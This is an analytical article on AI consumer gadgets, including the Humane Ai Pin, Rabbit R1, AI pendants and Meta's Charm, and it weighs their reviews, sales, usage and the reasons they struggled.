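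Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?* argues that HP could and should have refunded the owners itself. By buying the software and patents but not the pin business, HP may have avoided any legal duty to the pin's customers. Consumer Reports wants the law to make buyers of a connected product's technology responsible for the product's owners. That rule would make failing companies harder to sell, and some might close with nothing left for anyone. In this case, though, if about 7,000 pins were still in use, refunding all of them at the full launch price would have cost only $4.9 million, about 4 percent of what HP paid.

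### Reviews of the R1

The R1 got no better reviews than the Ai Pin, though it cost less than a third as much. Tom's Guide's *Rabbit R1 review* gave it one and a half stars after a week of testing. Engadget's reviewer called it a toy that failed at almost everything. In a video that nearly nine million people watched, Brownlee said it was barely reviewable.

In the Tom's Guide test, the R1 fell far short of the pizza order Lyu had demonstrated. For a ride of just over a mile, it showed Uber prices above $200. At Chapter House, a local restaurant, it listed six of the dozens of items on the menu and could not add any to the basket. When the reviewer asked for a particular burger from there, the R1 took nearly a minute to respond and offered a burger from Five Guys.

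The R1 handled simple questions better, but not reliably. It gave the score of the previous night's Yankees game and could answer a follow-up about home runs, which Siri could not. It then took 11 seconds to say how the stock market was doing. It twice misidentified a house plant that Google's app identified correctly, and it got all three grand totals wrong when asked to complete a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet error is the most worrying, because the R1 emailed back a finished file that looked right.

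TechRadar's reviewer could not sign in to DoorDash. TechRadar's *Rabbit R1 AI companion* scored the device 3.5 out of 5 for price, 3 for design and 2.5 for performance and battery life. The reviewer thought the R1 was impressive at translating Japanese videos and good at reading labels, but kept it in a pocket because an iPhone did everything better. By early May, the Fortune columnist David Meyer had reached the same conclusion in *You don't need an AI assistant in a box* (2024), which made an exception only for smartphones.

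### How many R1s Rabbit sold, and how many people used them

Rabbit sold roughly ten times as many devices as Humane, though the exact number is uncertain because the company's own figures conflict. *Rabbit Sells 130,000 R1 Units, Claims Early Bugs are Mostly Fixed* (tech360.tv, 2024) reported the company's June 2024 claim of 130,000 sales. Reports in September put the total at about 100,000. The June figure may have included undelivered orders, some of which buyers later cancelled. Lyu still says "more than 100,000", which is the safer figure.

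Far fewer people were using the device. Five months after launch, Lyu told the magazine Fast Company that it had 5,000 users. 9to5Google reported this as the number of R1s in use each day, while Davis, in The Verge's *Only 5,000 people are using the Rabbit R1 at any given time*, took it as the number of people using the device at any one moment.

Lyu probably meant that about 5,000 of the R1's 100,000 owners, or one in twenty, used it on a typical day. If 5,000 people were using it at every moment, that would total 120,000 hours a day, or an average of 72 minutes per owner. That much use is unlikely for a device that was built for short questions and that reviewers considered hardly worth taking out of a pocket.

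Even so, Lyu puts the R1's return rate below 5 percent, according to TechSpot's *Rabbit launches OS3, an agentic AI platform for desktop, Telegram, and iMessage* (2026). No one outside Rabbit has checked that figure, but it is believable. An unused R1 cost its owner nothing more, while an unused Ai Pin cost another $24 every month, which gave Humane's customers a strong reason to decide quickly whether to keep it. Some R1 buyers had also mainly wanted the free year of Perplexity. The return rate could therefore be low even if most of the devices went unused.

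### What the updates changed

The R1 got much better after its first reviews. TechRadar's *rabbit returns* (2025) counted more than 30 software updates and described the R1 as quite a different product from the one TechRadar first saw. Later that year, an Engadget writer who had used the original software found rabbitOS 2 a significant improvement, mainly because the touchscreen now worked like a phone's (*Rabbit plots its redemption arc*).

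Engadget's writer also used the "creations" feature to make a guitar tuner. The R1's agent prompted for a colour and whether to include a needle, then produced a working program in about five minutes. The writer enjoyed this but doubted that many people want to make their own apps, and pointed out that many tuner apps already exist for phones. Creations were also expensive at the time. Each one used at least one agent task, and Rabbit charged $30 for three tasks or $70 a month for thirty.

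Lyu told Engadget that the main reason better software had not brought in more buyers was that people did not want to carry a second device. He added that people do not trust an AI with some things on their phones, such as banking apps.

### Rabbit in late 2026

Rabbit no longer makes the R1. It is selling the remaining stock and has no plans for an R2, according to TechSpot's September report. The price is still $199. Downes (2026), in *rabbit r1*, quotes that price from Rabbit's website, along with a promise of unlimited AI conversations. He thought the device looked like fun but didn't really get it.

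Rabbit now puts most of its effort into OS3, an agent that works on Windows, Mac and Linux computers and takes instructions through a browser, Telegram or iMessage. rabbit (2026) announced the general release of OS3 on 22 September. The R1 can run OS3 but isn't required. OS3 has no subscription. Users connect it to a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and pay that company for what they use, or run a free model themselves. This solves Rabbit's problem of costs that rise as customers use its product more.

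Rabbit has continued to update the R1. The company's update history, *building in public*, lists three further versions of rabbitOS in 2026, one of which added Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. Rabbit also expects to release another gadget within months, a small computer called the Cyberdeck for people who write software by describing it to an AI. TechSpot's subheading, which describes the company as giving up on hardware, is therefore a little overstated.

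Rabbit has only 15 employees. A planned launch in India fell through in 2025 because of regulations. The company ran short of money, and some staff went on strike, saying it had not paid them for months. Lyu says Rabbit has since raised more money and is stable.

He also calls the R1 a business success, with a gross margin of 45 to 50 percent. At $199, that leaves $90 to $100 from each device after the cost of making it, or $9 million to $10 million from 100,000 devices. Rabbit has had to pay for salaries and servers since 2024, and has raised about $60 million from investors. The R1 probably made money on each sale but could not have supported the company by itself.

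### Friend, Limitless and Bee

The next group of gadgets did less. Friend, Limitless and Bee made small wearables that listen to the wearer's conversations and depend on a phone for nearly everything else, without trying to replace apps or order food.

| | Price | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | $99 to pre-order in 2024, $129 in 2025 | Companionship | Shipped in 2025; later reports conflict |
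| Limitless | $99 when announced | Recording and summarizing conversations | Meta bought the company in December 2025 and ended sales |
| Bee | $50, plus $19 a month | Summaries, reminders and to-do lists | Amazon bought the company in 2025 and kept the product going |

**Friend.** Avi Schiffmann began pitching this pendant in 2023 under the name Tab. It listens, and its chatbot sends comments to the wearer's phone. Schiffmann spent $1.8 million on the web address friend.com and, in 2025, more than $1 million on advertisements in New York's public transport system. Friend would have had to sell over 21,000 pendants at $129 each to take in the combined amount.

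The campaign made Friend famous, but most of the attention was negative. New Yorkers wrote on the posters, often to complain about surveillance or to tell readers to find real friends. Wired's reviewers found the pendant's remarks snide and unhelpful.

Schiffmann announced the pendant in July 2024, began shipping it a year later, and ran the advertisements that autumn. Reports differ on what happened next. Some describe a turn to software, others a second model at $249, and others the end of the product. These could all be true if Friend dropped the first pendant, concentrated on its chatbot for a while and then returned with a more expensive model, or if the $249 model was its last attempt before it gave up on hardware. Neither sequence is reliable without firm dates for the three events.

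**Limitless** had started with Rewind, software that recorded what people did on their computers so they could search it later. Its pendant did the same for speech. The wearer could clip it to a collar before a meeting and afterwards read a transcript, get a summary, or ask what a colleague had promised to do.

Limitless stopped selling its pendant when Meta bought the company, but said it would support existing customers until at least December 2026 and stop charging them for a subscription. These customers fared much better than Humane's, who had ten days' notice, but their devices also came to depend on a company they had not chosen.

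Bee sold the cheapest of the three devices, worn on the wrist or clipped to clothing. It listens through the day, transcribes conversations and suggests reminders. A reviewer at The Verge found that it could not always tell real conversations from television, so its daily summaries included things that had happened only on screen. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it was buying Bee, and was still selling and improving the device at the start of 2026.

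### The contrast with Meta's glasses

Reviewers in 2024 compared both gadgets with the Ray-Ban Meta glasses, an AI wearable that people already liked. Tom's Guide's R1 review recommended the glasses as the better choice in wearables. Wong was disappointed that the Ai Pin took worse photos than the glasses did. The pin sat low on the chest and tilted slightly downwards, so many of Wong's pictures were crooked or aimed too low. The glasses' camera sits beside the eye and points where the wearer is looking.

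Forrester's *Humane's Ai Pin Will Inspire The Very Device It Seeks To Replace* argued that the glasses put their technology into something people already wear, while the pin was a conspicuous object that wearers had to move whenever they took off a jacket. Wong noticed people staring at the white pin in shops and on the subway, and one man in a mall stopped abruptly.

The glasses have since far outsold every dedicated AI gadget. EssilorLuxottica, which owns Ray-Ban and makes the glasses with Meta, sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, its latest full year. That is over 60 times the known combined shipments of the Ai Pin and the R1.

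The comparison is a little unfair because people who never speak to the assistant can still use the glasses as sunglasses, a camera and headphones, and can have prescription lenses fitted. Sales of the glasses are therefore weak evidence of demand for AI on its own. They do show that people will wear a device with a camera and a microphone in public, which some critics of the Ai Pin had doubted.

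### Was the AI too weak?

People usually blame the failure of these gadgets on weak AI, poor hardware, a high price, or the fact that phones already did the job. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each reason fits each device. Limitless and Bee are harder to judge because larger companies bought both before it was clear whether they would succeed in the market.

| | AI too weak | Hardware poor | Price too high | Phone already did the job |
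|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai Pin | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| R1 | Yes at launch, less so later | Partly | No | Yes |
| Friend | Partly | Little evidence | No | Yes |
| Limitless | No | No | No | Partly |
| Bee | Partly | No | Device no, subscription perhaps | Partly |

Weak AI is a better explanation for the R1's problems at launch than for those of any other device here. Rabbit had sold the R1 on its ability to carry out tasks, but it could not reliably order food. The explanation fits the Ai Pin less well, because a better model would not have added a timer or access to a delivery account.

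The R1's history also suggests that weak AI was not the whole problem. Its hardware stayed the same while about 50 updates improved its software, so if weak AI had been the only problem, sales should have recovered as the agent got better. Yet Lyu's total is still the round number he gave in September 2024, and Rabbit has stopped production. This is not a clean test, because many people had read the first reviews and never looked again, and Rabbit had little money to tell them what had changed.

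### Was the hardware poor?

Heat, short battery life and a display that was invisible in sunlight would have spoiled the Ai Pin even with a perfect assistant. The design was unsuitable, but Humane had built it carefully. Wong thought the pin was as well made as an iPhone, and his survived a fall into a wet street during a storm with a barely visible dent.

Software updates eased the R1's worst hardware problems, battery drain and an unresponsive touchscreen, and the device later won design awards. The scroll wheel, which TechRadar's reviewer hated, mattered less once owners could tap the screen, and by late 2025 the hardware was no longer a good reason to avoid the R1.

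Hardware explains even less of what happened to the pendants. Their microphones, batteries and Bluetooth radios are hard to get badly wrong, and both Limitless and Bee promised days of use between charges.

### Was the price too high?

Price helps explain why so few people bought the Ai Pin. The R1 cost less than a third as much, had no subscription, and had about ten times as many buyers. But the pin still failed after Humane cut its price to $499 in October 2024, and by then the reviews had probably hurt sales more than the price had.

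Price explains much less about why people stopped using these devices. An R1 costs nothing to use after the $199 purchase, yet only about one in twenty owners used it on a given day. Reviewers are an even better test because they normally get their devices on loan. Engadget's reviewer had no $699 purchase to justify and still found no reason to put on the Ai Pin.

None of the pendants became a mass-market product either, even though they sold for $50 to $129, less than many headphones. Bee's subscription may have put some people off, since three months of it cost more than the device.

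### Did a phone already do the job?

This explanation fits the R1 best. A phone could do everything the R1 did at launch, usually faster, and the R1's owner nearly always had a phone too. Lyu had the most reason to reject this explanation, but his remark about carrying two devices amounts to the same one. The explanation also fits Friend, whose wearer has to read the chatbot's messages on a phone.

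It fits most of what the Ai Pin did, with some exceptions. Wong argued that translating with two fingers on the touchpad was quicker and more natural than taking out a phone and opening an app. He also thought critics were asking the wrong question, because the pin was meant to change people's relationship with technology, not to do a phone's tasks better. He described Humane's aim fairly, but wearers who still needed their phones for maps, email and banking did not see much of that change.

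Taken literally, though, the explanation would also rule out watches and headphones, which people buy by the million even though a phone can tell the time, count steps and play music. Those products do one or two things better than a phone, and their owners want those things every day. Tony Fadell, who led the development of the iPod, made a similar argument in an October 2026 talk at MIT, citing the R1, the Ai Pin and the Limitless pendant as first-generation AI devices that had not really met any need (IT之家's *“iPod之父”法德尔分析Rabbit R1等初代AI设备为何失败* (2026)).

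Fadell's criticism seems too harsh on Limitless. A phone can record a meeting, but recording a whole day drains its battery and the owner has to remember to start the app. A pendant that runs for days is better for all-day recording, and people who spend their workdays in meetings may want that often. Meta took the pendant off the market, so it is unknown whether enough of them would have paid for one.

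## How has the Charm been received so far?

Early opinion of the Charm is mixed. Muse is useful on the device, but phone owners can do nearly all the same things with the free app. The most detailed account is from Mark Gurman of Bloomberg, who used a Charm for a week. Most other coverage is launch news or commentary by writers who don't mention testing the device.

Orders opened on 1 December, so anyone who had finished a week's test by 5 December must have had a Charm before the public could buy one. Meta almost certainly supplied Gurman's, as companies normally do for reviewers, so his test is a poor guide to the delivery, setup and customer support that ordinary buyers will get.

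### A week with the Charm

Gurman got Muse to order food, book a haircut, handle email and calendar tasks, and post an Instagram Story. He had less success reaching people directly and talking to Muse over a weak connection. The table's last column is an interpretation of his results.

| Task | Result | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering food | Worked | Muse and the delivery service |
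| Booking a haircut | Worked | Muse and the salon |
| Email and calendar | Worked | Connected apps |
| Instagram Story | Worked | Muse and Meta's own network |
| Ordinary phone call | Not possible | The Charm's data-only mobile service |
| iMessage | Draft only, not sent | Apple |
| WhatsApp message | Did not work | Meta |
| Talking on a weak connection | Audio problems | The Charm and its network |

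The food order alone puts the Charm ahead of the Ai Pin, which had no delivery service, and of the R1 at launch, which often stalled. But that is mostly because of Muse. The Charm relayed a spoken request and the result, which a phone with the Muse app could also have done.

A list of successes also doesn't show how often Muse succeeds. Suppose it had an 80 percent chance of completing each of five tasks. A reviewer who tried each once would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing all five work (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), and might then reasonably call the agent reliable. But someone who ordered dinner through it every Friday would have a failed order about once every five weeks, and would probably go back to the delivery app.

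### Calls and messages

The iMessage result is probably due to Apple's rules. On an iPhone, another company's app can open a message with the text already filled in, but the user has to tap the send button. An agent can therefore write "running ten minutes late" but can't send it, so the draft is no help if the owner has left the phone at home.

The lack of WhatsApp messaging is harder to excuse because Meta owns WhatsApp. People can already chat with Muse there, so a Charm owner might well expect Muse to message friends there too. Encryption may be part of the reason it can't. WhatsApp encrypts personal messages so that only the devices of the people in the chat can decrypt them. To send messages for a user, Muse would need access to their account from a virtual machine in Meta's data centre. Meta could build this, but some users would object.

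These gaps and the lack of ordinary calls make it harder to leave the phone behind, as Meta invites people to do. In Gurman's test, the Charm could get dinner delivered but couldn't text a friend that the food had arrived. Email worked, though few people would use it for that.

The audio problems matter more than their place at the bottom of the list suggests, because voice is the main way to use the Charm. Live speech breaks up if parts of it arrive late or go missing, while a written message still makes sense if it arrives three seconds late. Meta could make this less annoying with software, for example by having the Charm record a whole request and send it once the signal improves. But that would slow down the conversation, and speed is the Charm's main selling point.

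### A bold headline and cautious advice

Gurman finds little that the Charm can do that Muse's phone and watch apps can't, and he advises people new to Muse to try a free app first. The headline on his article, however, presents the Charm as poised to rival the phone.

The headline is about where Gurman expects computing to go, and the advice is about what to buy this month, so they don't strictly contradict each other. His test supports the advice much better than the headline. It showed that one experienced technology reporter could run errands by talking to an agent, but it could not show that millions of people would rather talk than tap, or that people who prefer talking would need a new device to do it.

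Trying the app first is free and shows people how often they use Muse. The Charm mostly adds speed, so its value depends on how often someone would use it. If it saves five seconds per request compared with taking out a phone and opening the app, someone who makes ten requests a day would save about five hours a year and might think that worth $299. Someone who makes two requests a week would save less than nine minutes a year.

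GeekRadar describes two plausible ways to use a Charm: as a Muse button on Wi-Fi at a desk or around the house, or on a walk without a phone. The first is cheaper because only the second needs a paid mobile plan after the free year. But a person at a desk usually has a phone or computer within reach, so the Charm saves the least time there. It is more useful on a walk, but it needs a mobile signal.

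### Other early reactions

According to GeekRadar, Bell tried ordering through Muse for Engadget and had to set up a payment method during the process. That was a test of shopping with Muse, so it isn't evidence about the Charm itself. TechSpot labelled its launch report a "First look" but described no hands-on use. Even a long test would not have settled its main concerns, which were the second-year price, the access Muse needs and the storage of meeting audio.

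Engadget and Siegler both compared the Charm to a Tamagotchi, the digital keychain pet that children carried in the late 1990s. Both devices have a small rounded case and a cartoon character on the screen. The comparison is partly a compliment, since Tamagotchis sold in the tens of millions, but they were also a fad. A Tamagotchi held its owners' attention because they had to feed and care for it, whereas Meta wants the Charm's owner to give Muse a job and then forget about it.

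Siegler thinks little of the device itself but calls the free year of mobile service "actually quite a deal". He compares it to the free mobile connection that Amazon included with the first Kindle e-reader so that it would work straight out of the box.

The comparison with the Kindle works better for the first day of ownership than for later use. Amazon charged Kindle owners no monthly fee because they used the connection mainly to buy books, which earned Amazon money. Meta's offer ends after 12 months. Muse can also shop, but an owner who mostly uses the Charm to ask about the weather and record meetings generates no sales to help Meta cover the cost of the connection.

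Siegler argues more broadly that it doesn't much matter whether the Charm is a hit. He sees it as a signal of Meta's plans and one of many devices that will run Muse, alongside glasses, a watch and eventually a phone. According to Siegler, Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, neither confirmed nor denied a phone when Gurman asked about it on a podcast.

That is a reasonable way to judge Meta's strategy, but it should not reassure anyone thinking of buying a Charm, because if Meta can absorb the device's failure, it can also stop supporting it. The argument is also hard to test, since its supporters could call even poor sales a useful experiment.

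### Will people pay for a new kind of device?

In a report that draws on CNBC's launch coverage, Sunil writes that unnamed experts are unsure whether people will buy a new kind of device when their phones and smart glasses can already handle AI tasks.

The doubt is about whether the category should exist at all, so even a very good Charm would not remove it. The mention of smart glasses is especially awkward for Meta because it sells the best-known ones.

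Meta partly agrees, since Bosworth assumes that most users won't want every device in his "constellation". On that view, the Charm is for people who won't wear glasses or don't want a camera on their face.

On its product page, Meta makes a more practical promise that owners can reach Muse with one press, and that Muse will do research, track prices and sort out scheduling while they are at lunch. Only the one-press access depends on the Charm, since Muse does the other tasks for phone users too.

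Sunil also objects that Zuckerberg has not explained what sets the Charm apart from other AI pendants. Calling it the fastest way to talk to Muse only compares it with other ways of reaching Muse. But the Charm differs fairly clearly from pendants such as Friend and Bee, because it has its own mobile connection and an agent that can place an order. Gurman's test suggests that this difference is real. The experts question whether it is worth $299 to many people, and one reviewer's week with the device is not enough to tell.

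Sunil does see Muse's existing popularity as one reason for optimism, and thinks the Charm could find some success if that popularity carries over.

### OpenAI's planned device

The experts also noted that the Charm has arrived before any hardware from OpenAI. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to pay about $6.5 billion for io, a start-up co-founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design. Alan Dye, whose lab at Meta worked on the Charm, used to work under Ive at Apple. Ive has publicly called the Ai Pin and the R1 very poor products.

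OpenAI has revealed little about what it is making. Some of the firmest statements come from a lawsuit over the name "io". In June 2025, io's hardware chief, Tang Tan, told the court that the prototype was not a wearable or an in-ear device. In February 2026, OpenAI said in the same case that it would not ship its first device before the end of February 2027. If that still holds, the Charm will have been on sale for almost three months by the earliest date OpenAI's device could ship.

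| | Charm | OpenAI's first device |
|---|---|---|
| On sale | Since December 2026, in the US | Not before the end of February 2027, by OpenAI's statement of February 2026 |
| Form | Pocket device that can hang from a bag or keys | Not a wearable or an in-ear device, by io's statement of June 2025 |
| Price | $299 | Not announced |
| Independent tests | Gurman's week | None |

Siegler thinks the two companies want much the same thing. OpenAI, Amazon and SpaceX have all denied that they are building a phone, but Siegler argues that these denials miss the point. The companies may hope to make the iPhone less central to people's lives with a set of new devices, rather than challenge it directly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has similarly compared using a modern phone to walking through Times Square and promised something calmer.

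Its early start gives Meta some months to learn what owners ask for and what annoys them. OpenAI can learn some of this from published reviews without selling a device, and it has far more users to sell to. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, while Meta reports more than 10 million monthly users for Muse. OpenAI also has a personal assistant called Dots, and Siegler counts both Dots and Muse among the few assistants that finally feel close to working.

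A better-designed device from OpenAI would still have some of the problems Gurman encountered. Apple controls iMessage, so the device, like the Charm, could probably draft a message there but not send it. OpenAI would also need Meta's cooperation to send messages or post Stories on WhatsApp and Instagram, which Meta owns.

### Sales, deliveries and returns

Meta has published no sales figures for the Charm. There are no reliable figures for delivery times either.

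It is too early for a meaningful return rate. The Charm reached Meta's stores on 3 December, and many of the first ones will be Christmas presents that stay unopened until then. Humane began delivering the Ai Pin in April 2024, and returns first exceeded new sales in the period from May to August. Even if the Charm followed the same pattern, there would be little sign of it before January.

Evidence of lasting use will take longer still. Rabbit's chief executive gave his figure of 5,000 users five months after the R1 launched, by which time most owners had evidently stopped using theirs. The Charm will have been out for five months in May 2027. A count of active Charms would be more useful than a sales total, and Meta should be able to produce one because every request passes through its servers. Meta has not said whether it will publish such a count.
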